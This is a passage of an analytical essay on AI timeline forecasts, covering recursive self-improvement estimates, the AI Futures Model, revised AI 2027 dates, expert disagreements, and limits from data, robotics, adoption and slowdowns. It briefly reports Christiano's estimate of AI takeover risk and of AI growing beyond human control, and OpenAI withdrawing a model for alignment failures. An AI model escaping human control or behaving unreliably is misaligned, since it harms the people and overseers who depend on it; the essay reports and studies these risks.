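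They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. The authors think fourfold is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

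That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because they use an average. If the gain per point rose steadily from zero over those 16 points, an average of 9% means it reached about 17% by the end, which is above the threshold. But labour is only part of research, and with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a 17% gain in labour raises research effort by only about 9%. Replacing the fourfold figure with the 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value from METR's survey of technical workers cuts the average to between 2 and 4% per point. The loop would then have to be about four to seven times as strong to sustain itself.

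Naam reached a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026, estimating that the loop needed to be five to ten times stronger. He still expects very rapid progress and acknowledges that he may be underestimating AI, as many forecasters have. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, told Patel that a model can write far more code than a person without making its user a hundred times more productive, because the work stalls wherever the model is weak.

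METR later found that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining, because AI could raise the pace to that level without raising it further. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much each further improvement adds, so the most useful evidence would be a series of such measurements from the same company.

Davidson's model and *GATE* include a second loop, in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the first, so the two together could be self-sustaining even if neither would be on its own. The second loop is slower because factories and power stations take years to build, but it gives people who doubt a software-only explosion a reason to expect acceleration later.

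### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project uses a computer simulation of the same loop to produce dates. Its authors choose a range of values for each uncertain quantity, run the simulation many times and count how often each milestone arrives by each year. The simulation has three stages:

1. Chips and software increase effective compute until the company has an automated coder. The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute this takes. AI that can do part of the coding already speeds up research a little.
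2. With coding automated, research taste becomes the main human contribution. The AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, until it matches the best researchers in the company. At that point the AI is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).
3. AI now does the research that improves AI. Its growing skill and numbers compete with the rising difficulty of new ideas and the limited supply of chips, and the balance determines how quickly a SAR leads to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and then to superintelligence.

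The value of r matters most in the third stage. A simulation may take many years to get from a SAR to superintelligence if new ideas become harder to find more quickly, but it takes only months if taste improves quickly. Lifland and Kokotajlo choose different values, and readers can enter their own on the project's website.

In February 2026, before the events late that year, Thomas Kwa of METR reduced the AI Futures Model to eight parameters and got similar dates. He estimated that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. The larger model's extra detail evidently wasn't producing its dates by itself, which is reassuring. But the agreement is weak independent support for those dates, because Kwa kept the larger model's basic structure.

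### Five forecasts in nineteen months

The project's authors have moved their dates several times, first later and then earlier. The table gives each author's median, and the milestone varies by row because they didn't always publish a date for the same one.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, *AI 2027* | 2028 for the intelligence explosion | 2031 for TED-AI |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 for an automated coder | Early 2032 for an automated coder, 2035 for TED-AI |
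| April 2026 | Mid-2028 for an automated coder | Mid-2030 for an automated coder |
| August 2026 | About the end of 2028 for a SAR | About 2030 for a SAR |
| November 2026 | 2027 for a SAR | 2027 for a SAR |

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing, a year earlier than the 2028 in the first row. The group left the story set in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

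The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model. The project attributed the delay largely to expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the model's published dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, but attributes the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. In January the project changed the model's default settings from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's to reduce public confusion, according to a summary of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

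By April the dates were moving the other way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's forecasts earlier, by more than a year for the automated coder and about a year and a half for TED-AI. The August update changed little, and the group said it was somewhat more confident. Less than three months later METR published its assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given that outcome less than a 4% chance.

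They then dated the arrival of a SAR in several new ways:

| Method in November 2026 | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's help per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
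| Use a small model by Davidson, assuming an explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement among the six methods is less impressive than it seems, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic and one assumes the explosion that sceptics doubt. The fourth method extends the quantity that Cunningham and colleagues estimate at 9%, on the grounds that it must have been rising recently.

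The last method discards more than 96% of the simulations and keeps the few that matched METR's figure, which is reasonable only if the figure is right. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 90% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Starting from a 4% chance, the report should raise the probability only to 16%. If the 20% were 5% instead, the probability would rise to 43%. A forecaster who trusted either the old model or METR's estimate should therefore have doubted the other, and doubting the model means doubting the simulations that were kept as well. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model, but couldn't reach strong conclusions. They also found that the dates move later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

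### How *AI 2027* has done so far

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reviewed their 2025 predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Second Thoughts reports that they estimated events had moved at 65% of the predicted pace overall. It argues that this figure makes the scenario look more accurate than it was, because it mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction, but AI's speed-up of research was at only 17%.

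The scenario's defenders replied that revenue later overtook the prediction. By November, Lifland and colleagues also put AI's speed-up of research five months ahead of the scenario. In February the speed-up had been far behind, the worst result of any prediction, and it's the prediction that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Much of the change must come from how people measured it. The February grade came before anyone outside Anthropic had examined its internal data, and the November grade relies on an estimate that METR's own staff thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

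Naam still thinks the scenario is well ahead of reality, and that the gap is growing, because AI reliably completes only short tasks inside OpenAI and Google. His view and the scenario can both be partly right, because a company's models can improve faster while its AI agents remain unreliable on long projects.

These swings are a reason to trust the project's openness about its dates more than the dates themselves. A forecaster should change a date when strong evidence arrives, and a reply in the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had already named studies of AI's speed-up as better evidence than time horizons. One surprise at 4% is also to be expected from people who make many forecasts. But if a single report can move Lifland's median for a SAR from about 2030 to 2027, another could move it back. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, argues that people should have made a large part of this change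 months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace. He adds that the dates are so unstable because, in exponential growth, a small change in acceleration makes a large difference to when things happen.

### Kokotajlo, Erdil and Christiano

Kokotajlo told Patel that AI is slightly more likely than not to take over AI research fully in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate a lot after that, with some uncertainty. Today's weaknesses, such as needing far more examples than a person does, would disappear fairly quickly as research sped up, leaving AI that learns flexibly from all kinds of experience. He therefore thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is more likely than not.

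Erdil says he disagrees with both Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly over the second step. An explosion would require AI to make so much better use of a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data that the loop continued through many orders of magnitude before stopping. The loop might then produce ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give an explosion a high probability, and puts it at 10 to 20% over the next three years.

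The estimates of r support Erdil's view of the evidence. They lie on both sides of 1, and even a value above 1 wouldn't show that the loop could last through many orders of magnitude. But they don't show that an explosion is unlikely, and Kokotajlo could reply that the same uncertainty rules out being confident that one won't happen. If both men gave a 75% chance that AI takes over AI research before 2029, Kokotajlo would put the chance of both that and a large acceleration afterward at about 53% if he thought the acceleration 70% likely to follow, and Erdil would put it at 15% if he thought it 20% likely.

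Before the recent evidence, other specialists' views were closer to Erdil's. In a METR study from August 2025, described by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. These forecasters must have thought ten years of progress in six months even less likely, since that would be a much larger acceleration.

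Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year looks more cautious than Kokotajlo's forecast, but it covers a shorter period. If the chance were the same in the second year, it would be 56% over two years. He told Patel that AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still become so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. On this view, AI research could accelerate itself without AI first gathering experience in the outside world.

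He puts the risk of an AI takeover within the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if companies go ahead at full speed. He wants them to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He focuses on algorithms because he thinks the danger lies in software. A limit on new chips would do little to stop an intelligence explosion that runs on the chips companies already have.

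### From 2027 to 2040 with one number

To see how much r alone affects the timeline, suppose forecasters agree that a SAR arrives in April 2027, that the first doubling of software efficiency after that takes one month, and that superintelligence requires ten doublings. They disagree only about r and how fast computing power grows. The middle column assumes that computing power grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, roughly what falling prices would provide on a constant budget.

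| r | Chips stay fixed | Computing power grows 1.3-fold a year | Computing power doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 0.7 | 2031 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 0.6 | 2041 | 2033 | 2030 |
| 0.5 | 2112 | 2039 | 2033 |

With the supply of chips fixed, lowering r from 1.2 to 0.6 moves the arrival of superintelligence from 2027 to 2041, and lowering it to 0.5 moves it into the next century. All these values are within the range that published estimates allow. The starting assumptions favor early dates, since the first doubling might take several months and superintelligence might need far more than ten doublings.

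At r = 1.2, the explosion ends before new chips can affect it. At lower values, the supply of chips shifts the timeline by years or decades, so someone who doubts the explosion also has to forecast investment and manufacturing. Erdil's median of 2040 is similar to the dates that an r of about 0.5 produces when computing power grows slowly. However, he didn't derive it from a value of r, and it is for full automation, a broader event than the one in the table.

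Nobody knows r, so each forecaster's median depends on how likely they think an explosion is. Erdil's figures, taken as 20% before 2029 and 50% by 2040, imply a 37.5% chance that full automation arrives between 2029 and 2040 if there is no explosion. A forecaster who accepts that 37.5% and spreads it evenly over the eleven years, but thinks an explosion is 35% likely, would have a median of about 2036. Raising the chance of an explosion to 50%, with nothing else changed, would move the median to 2029.

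## Skills, data and real-world limits outside AI research

Someone can accept that AI will take over AI research in 2027 and still expect superintelligence decades later. A system that excels at AI research might still be unable to edit a film, negotiate a merger or wire a house. Even AI that beat human experts at everything might take decades to change the economy. Many forecasts of later dates depend on one of these two claims.

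People who give longer estimates point to an ability that today's methods lack, scarce data outside computing, and the slow pace of the physical world and of organisations. Governments and companies may also slow AI down on purpose, even if the technology would allow faster progress.

### A missing ability

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. People learn most of what they know about the world by seeing and touching it, he says, and text leaves most of that out. He also gave a mathematical reason to doubt models that write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

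(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model averages one error per thousand tokens, a 500-token answer is correct 61% of the time, but a 10,000-token answer is correct only about once in 22,000 tries.

The weak point in LeCun's formula is its assumption that models can't recover from errors. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described models that react to their own reasoning and correct themselves when an approach isn't working. According to his account in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, OpenAI's claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem took 88 hours. Work that long would be hopeless if errors built up as the formula assumes.

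Marcus's main complaint is that neural networks do well on problems close to their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. GPT-6 Astra is evidence for this, because it succeeded at some everyday tasks in one run and failed at them in the next. His record on specific tasks is mixed. In 2022 he offered to bet that AI would pass fewer than three of his five tests for AGI by 2029. One test was to turn mathematicians' proofs into a form a computer can check, and Claude's reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is in that form. Another, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, still looks difficult.

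Patel's 2025 essay argued that AI models lack the human ability to learn on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, and rated the models five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts. A human editor improves over months of feedback, but the models lost whatever they had learned when a session ended. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small company's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 it could learn an office job as well as a person does.

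Greenblatt replied that this was a difference of degree. People learn on the job by noticing what went well and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI was worse at judging its own work and needed more examples, but it was improving at both. He put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, more than 3,000 times as much. A method that learned as much as a person does from the same amount of computation would therefore produce vastly superhuman AI almost immediately. The lack of this ability could delay superintelligence for a long time, but a single discovery could also supply it.

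In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was still "moderately bearish" about the short term. He argued that if companies were close to a human-like learner, there would be little point in training models separately to use a web browser or Excel. Less than a year later, he predicted that by 2030 AI would be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" (quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*). That level is close to the AI Futures Project's standard for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), and much easier to reach than its standard for superintelligence.

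Patel still thinks AI needs to learn as people do, but he now expects it to gain that ability in a different way. He thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". But a computer can check many results in AI research, as it can in mathematics, so AI could become superb at research while remaining a poor editor. It could then make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, including learning as people do.

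This answer works only if AI research doesn't need the missing ability. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If choosing good experiments requires generalising as well as people do, AI would be unable to do the research needed to fix the problem.

Recent results have overtaken some sceptical predictions and left others open:

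| Prediction or test | Made in | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: text alone can't teach a model that pushing a table moves the objects on it | 2022 | Wrong |
| Marcus: turn mathematicians' proofs into checkable form by 2029 | 2022 | Probably passed |
| Marcus: cook in an arbitrary kitchen by 2029 | 2022 | Not passed |
| Median AI researcher: no solution to a major open mathematics problem until about 2054 | 2024 | Probably wrong |
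| Patel: even odds that AI learns an office job like a person by 2032 | 2025 | Open |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI: AGI is a decade away | 2025 | Open |

The failed predictions mostly concerned language and mathematics, so they are only weak evidence against the predictions still open, which concern learning over months or acting in the physical world.

### Fields with slow or vague feedback

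AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate large numbers of mathematics problems, keep those whose answers check out, and use them for training. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Most jobs have no similar way to generate and check training data. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a worker may get conflicting feedback from different people, there may be several good ways to do the job, and the results may be mixed. Writing is one example. Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that AI systems "remain remarkably bad" at it, in the same week that he reported the Riemann proof.

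The same worry applies to the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to TED-AI, which METR's report doesn't cover. Tadepalli finds it "generally plausible" that tasks without clear answers will hold AI back at this step, but says he hasn't thought about it nearly enough to join the debate.

Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, told Transformer that the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion. Some of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and describing their work aloud. He thinks the AI would first need months of recordings. He expects the first attempt to learn from them to fail, and researchers to need more time to work out how to use them. Such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

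Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice tasks for AI developers and already has this problem. Only experts at attacking models can build the tasks that train a model to resist malicious instructions, and there are few of them to hire. McIntyre warns that rushing will "just produce slop".

Davidson expects AI to need much less data once it learns more efficiently. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's cars needed, so efficient learning is clearly possible. An AI that quickly mastered law, video games and drug discovery would probably have found a general way of learning, and might need only a little real-world data to confirm that it worked in other fields. AI companies' spending on outside data, which has risen to billions of dollars a year, should also help.

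Patel also has some evidence that better data doesn't always require experts in each field. With Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, he compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without knowing law or medicine. But the study covers only pretraining, while McIntyre's experts are needed for the training that follows.

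Kokotajlo, speaking to Patel, expects the need for so much data to "melt away relatively quickly" as AI research speeds up. How far that would help depends on how long a field takes to show whether a decision was right. Suppose an AI has to learn by trial and error, and can't begin one round until it knows the result of the last:

| Time to learn the result | 100 rounds | 10 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
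| One day | 3 months | 10 days | 3 days |
| One month | 8 years | 10 months | 3 months |
| Two years | 200 years | 20 years | 6 years |

More efficient learning cuts the number of rounds, which could turn centuries into years. It can't make a two-year result arrive sooner.

This limit should delay superintelligence more than it delays TED-AI. Human experts in slow fields learned from the same scarce results, and much of what they know is in books and records that an AI can read. An AI may therefore need little new evidence to match them, but to far surpass them it might need results that nobody has yet seen.

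Many copies of an AI could also gather experience at once and share it. A million copies working for a month would accumulate more than 80,000 years of experience. But they would first need a million jobs, so getting around the data shortage this way depends partly on how quickly businesses adopt AI.

### The physical world

Slow progress in robotics matters for Erdil's full automation, the survey question about every occupation, and most forecasts of transformative AI. It doesn't directly delay SAR or TED-AI, because neither has to do physical work.

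People often expect robots to come late because of Moravec's old observation that movement is harder for computers than reasoning, but even some people who expect slow change don't accept it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called it "neither true nor useful" in a January 2026 essay, which he and Kapoor list in *At a glance*.

Brooks, whose date of 2200 for AGI was the latest in Ford's book, made a more testable case. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions, many of them giving the earliest year in which he thought something could happen:

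| Milestone | No earlier than |
|---|---|
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any American home | 2026 |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 |
| The home robot as an expensive product | 2030 |
| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | 2030 |
| The home robot at an affordable price | 2035 |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 |

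Brooks allows nine years between a demonstration and an affordable product, so a forecaster who dates the arrival of robots by the first impressive video is predicting a different event. However, predictions like Brooks's are wrong only if something happens earlier than predicted, so a cautious forecaster can build a good record without knowing when anything will happen.

Erdil expects faster progress in the short term. He told Patel that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online games shop Steam and control robots that do simple physical tasks, like folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Yet his median for full automation is 2040. Folding laundry on a table is much easier than rewiring an old house, where every wall is different and a mistake can start a fire. Both men could be right about the next few years, because a robot can fold shirts without dexterous hands.

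Predictions about automating construction have been too optimistic before. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer, Mounk, recalls that someone now famous in Silicon Valley told him in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers on a nearby field within eighteen months. In 2026 California's housing shortage was as bad as ever.

Science also depends on physical work. Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, two of them spent thinking and eight waiting for experiments and trials. AI that thinks a hundred times faster cuts the total only to about eight years. If it also chooses experiments well enough to need only half as many, the total falls to about four. Optimists and sceptics disagree largely about how many experiments better thinking can replace.

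AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives some support to both short and long timelines. It can do in minutes what used to take a laboratory months or years. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out over roughly fifty years. In a field without such a collection, somebody has to do experiments to produce the data first.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes another reason to doubt that intelligence alone drives discovery. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. If ideas appear once the knowledge they depend on exists, adding a million brilliant thinkers may bring less progress than their number suggests. This argument is weaker for AI that can also produce that knowledge, at least in mathematics and computing, where it needs no laboratory.

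### Adoption

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI will change the world slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but still count as "normal" technologies in the essay's sense. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades.

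They divide the process into stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as language models, and *innovation* turns those methods into products. People and companies then decide to use the products and, over a longer period, reorganise their work around them, a process called *diffusion*. Each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital may buy a diagnostic tool in a month but need years to test it, train staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and change how doctors work.

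Narayanan and Kapoor also reject superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They replace intelligence with two concepts, capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A system can be very capable without having the money, equipment or permission to change anything, and people with good tools can become more powerful without becoming more intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI, and controlling it to become a growing share of human work.

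Their objection is strongest against definitions that put every mind on a single scale, such as the AI Futures Project's requirement that superintelligence be twice as far ahead as the best humans are. It is weaker against TED-AI, which has to match experts at one task after another. Someone who finds "superintelligence" a confused idea can still ask when AI will beat the best lawyers, chemists and programmers.

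*AI as Normal Technology* doesn't claim that AI will stop improving. One forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, interprets Narayanan's comments as allowing for something very much like AGI within the next few decades. Another post, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that adoption is slow but argues that the original essay still understates how much AI could change human life.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to AI researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said their framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through self-improving AI. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think any milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

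In September 2026, after Anthropic reported how much of its research Claude led, Narayanan compared AI research to software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected an explosion of new software once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies had since reached that point, but they still needed engineers, released software only moderately faster, and had no clear evidence that users were better off. He expects something similar when AI can do every research task that people know how to specify. People would still do the work between those tasks, which would limit the pace of research.

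This is a reasonable starting assumption, but METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence against it, because the estimate measures how fast the models improve rather than how much code or how many agents the company has. OpenAI fits Narayanan's comparison better. According to Mother Jones, it found only a small increase in its models' rate of improvement on a similar measure.

Evidence on business use in 2026 is mixed too. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Perplexity's and OpenAI's AI browsers struggled to attract users, and that a trial of OpenAI's checkout service at Walmart had underwhelming results. About half of the people using Walmart's app had tried its own shopping assistant, and those who had placed orders 35% larger than other customers'. People planning a big order may be more likely to ask for help, so this doesn't show that the assistant increased sales.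 The article predicts that even if progress stopped, the AI already in use would take more than a decade to spread through institutions.

Revenue at the leading AI companies more than tripled in the first seven months of 2026, which suggests faster adoption. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion a year by July, still less than a tenth of 1% of the world's annual output of roughly $120 trillion. If that revenue tripled every year, it would equal 10% of today's output in a little over four years. Few technologies grow that fast for long, but AI's small share today doesn't prove that it will stay small.

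Patel argued in 2025 that large companies were slow to adopt AI because it was hard to get humanlike work out of the models, not because their managers were stodgy. If he was right, adoption could speed up sharply once AI can learn on the job, since a company could bring in an AI much as it hires a person. If the main obstacles are regulation, liability and habit, better AI will speed up adoption less.

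Slow adoption delays economic effects much more than it delays capability. An AI company can use a new model for research as soon as it finishes training, without waiting for customers, insurers or regulators. TED-AI could therefore exist inside one company while output and employment statistics looked almost normal. Adoption still affects capability somewhat, because customers' spending pays for chips and their use of AI provides data. Noahpinion cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each further unit of AI progress has cost more research money. If that continues, companies will need rapidly growing sales to maintain the pace of progress.

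### Deliberate slowdown

These limits concern how fast AI can advance, but companies and governments may choose to go slower. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should be able to slow down or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Three months later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a bill to ban superintelligence.

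Some AI development has already slowed. Mowshowitz reports in thezvi's *AI #188* that OpenAI withdrew what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning the model didn't reliably behave as intended. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so the withdrawal delayed that line of models by less than two months. Anthropic's delay to its next large training run was similarly short, at six weeks or more. Leading technology companies also signed a White House accord on AI safety, which allowed AI developers to meet and agree on safety standards but was only "morally binding".

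thezvi's *AI #197* covers two further proposals. Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI development, with five things that legislation should include. OpenAI suggested tracking *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, to help companies pace their progress. A shared measure would make it easier to check an agreement, but perplexity misses whatever a model learns in later training. Developers could comply with a limit on it and still make much more capable systems.

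The effect of a slowdown on a forecast depends on its form and on how much work remains:

| Wait without a slowdown | After a six-week halt | After a two-year halt | At half speed throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| 10 years | 10.1 years | 12 years | 20 years |
| 50 years | 50.1 years | 52 years | 100 years |

The table assumes that everyone slows down and that progress later resumes at its old pace. If the leading company stops alone and its closest rival is six months behind, a two-year halt delays superintelligence by only six months. If training halts but chip production continues, the delay would also be shorter than the halt, because developers would restart with more chips.

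Kokotajlo wants AI companies to slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Their forecasts for 2027 can still be compared if both describe a world without a pause, but predicting what will actually happen also requires estimating how people will respond. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that if the companies or governments limit the pace, "these timelines become longer".

That response probably depends on how fast AI is advancing. A forecaster might give a 50% chance that AI is on course for superintelligence in 2028. She expects alarming events to make a long slowdown 60% likely if it is, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 10% if it isn't. Her probability of superintelligence in 2028 should then be 20%, which is 50% multiplied by the 40% chance that no slowdown happens when AI is on course. Using her overall 35% chance of a slowdown would give about 33%, which is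 too high because a slowdown is most likely in the cases where superintelligence was close. A forecaster who expects superintelligence very soon, and expects people to notice it coming, should therefore predict a noticeably later date than she would if she ignored slowdowns.
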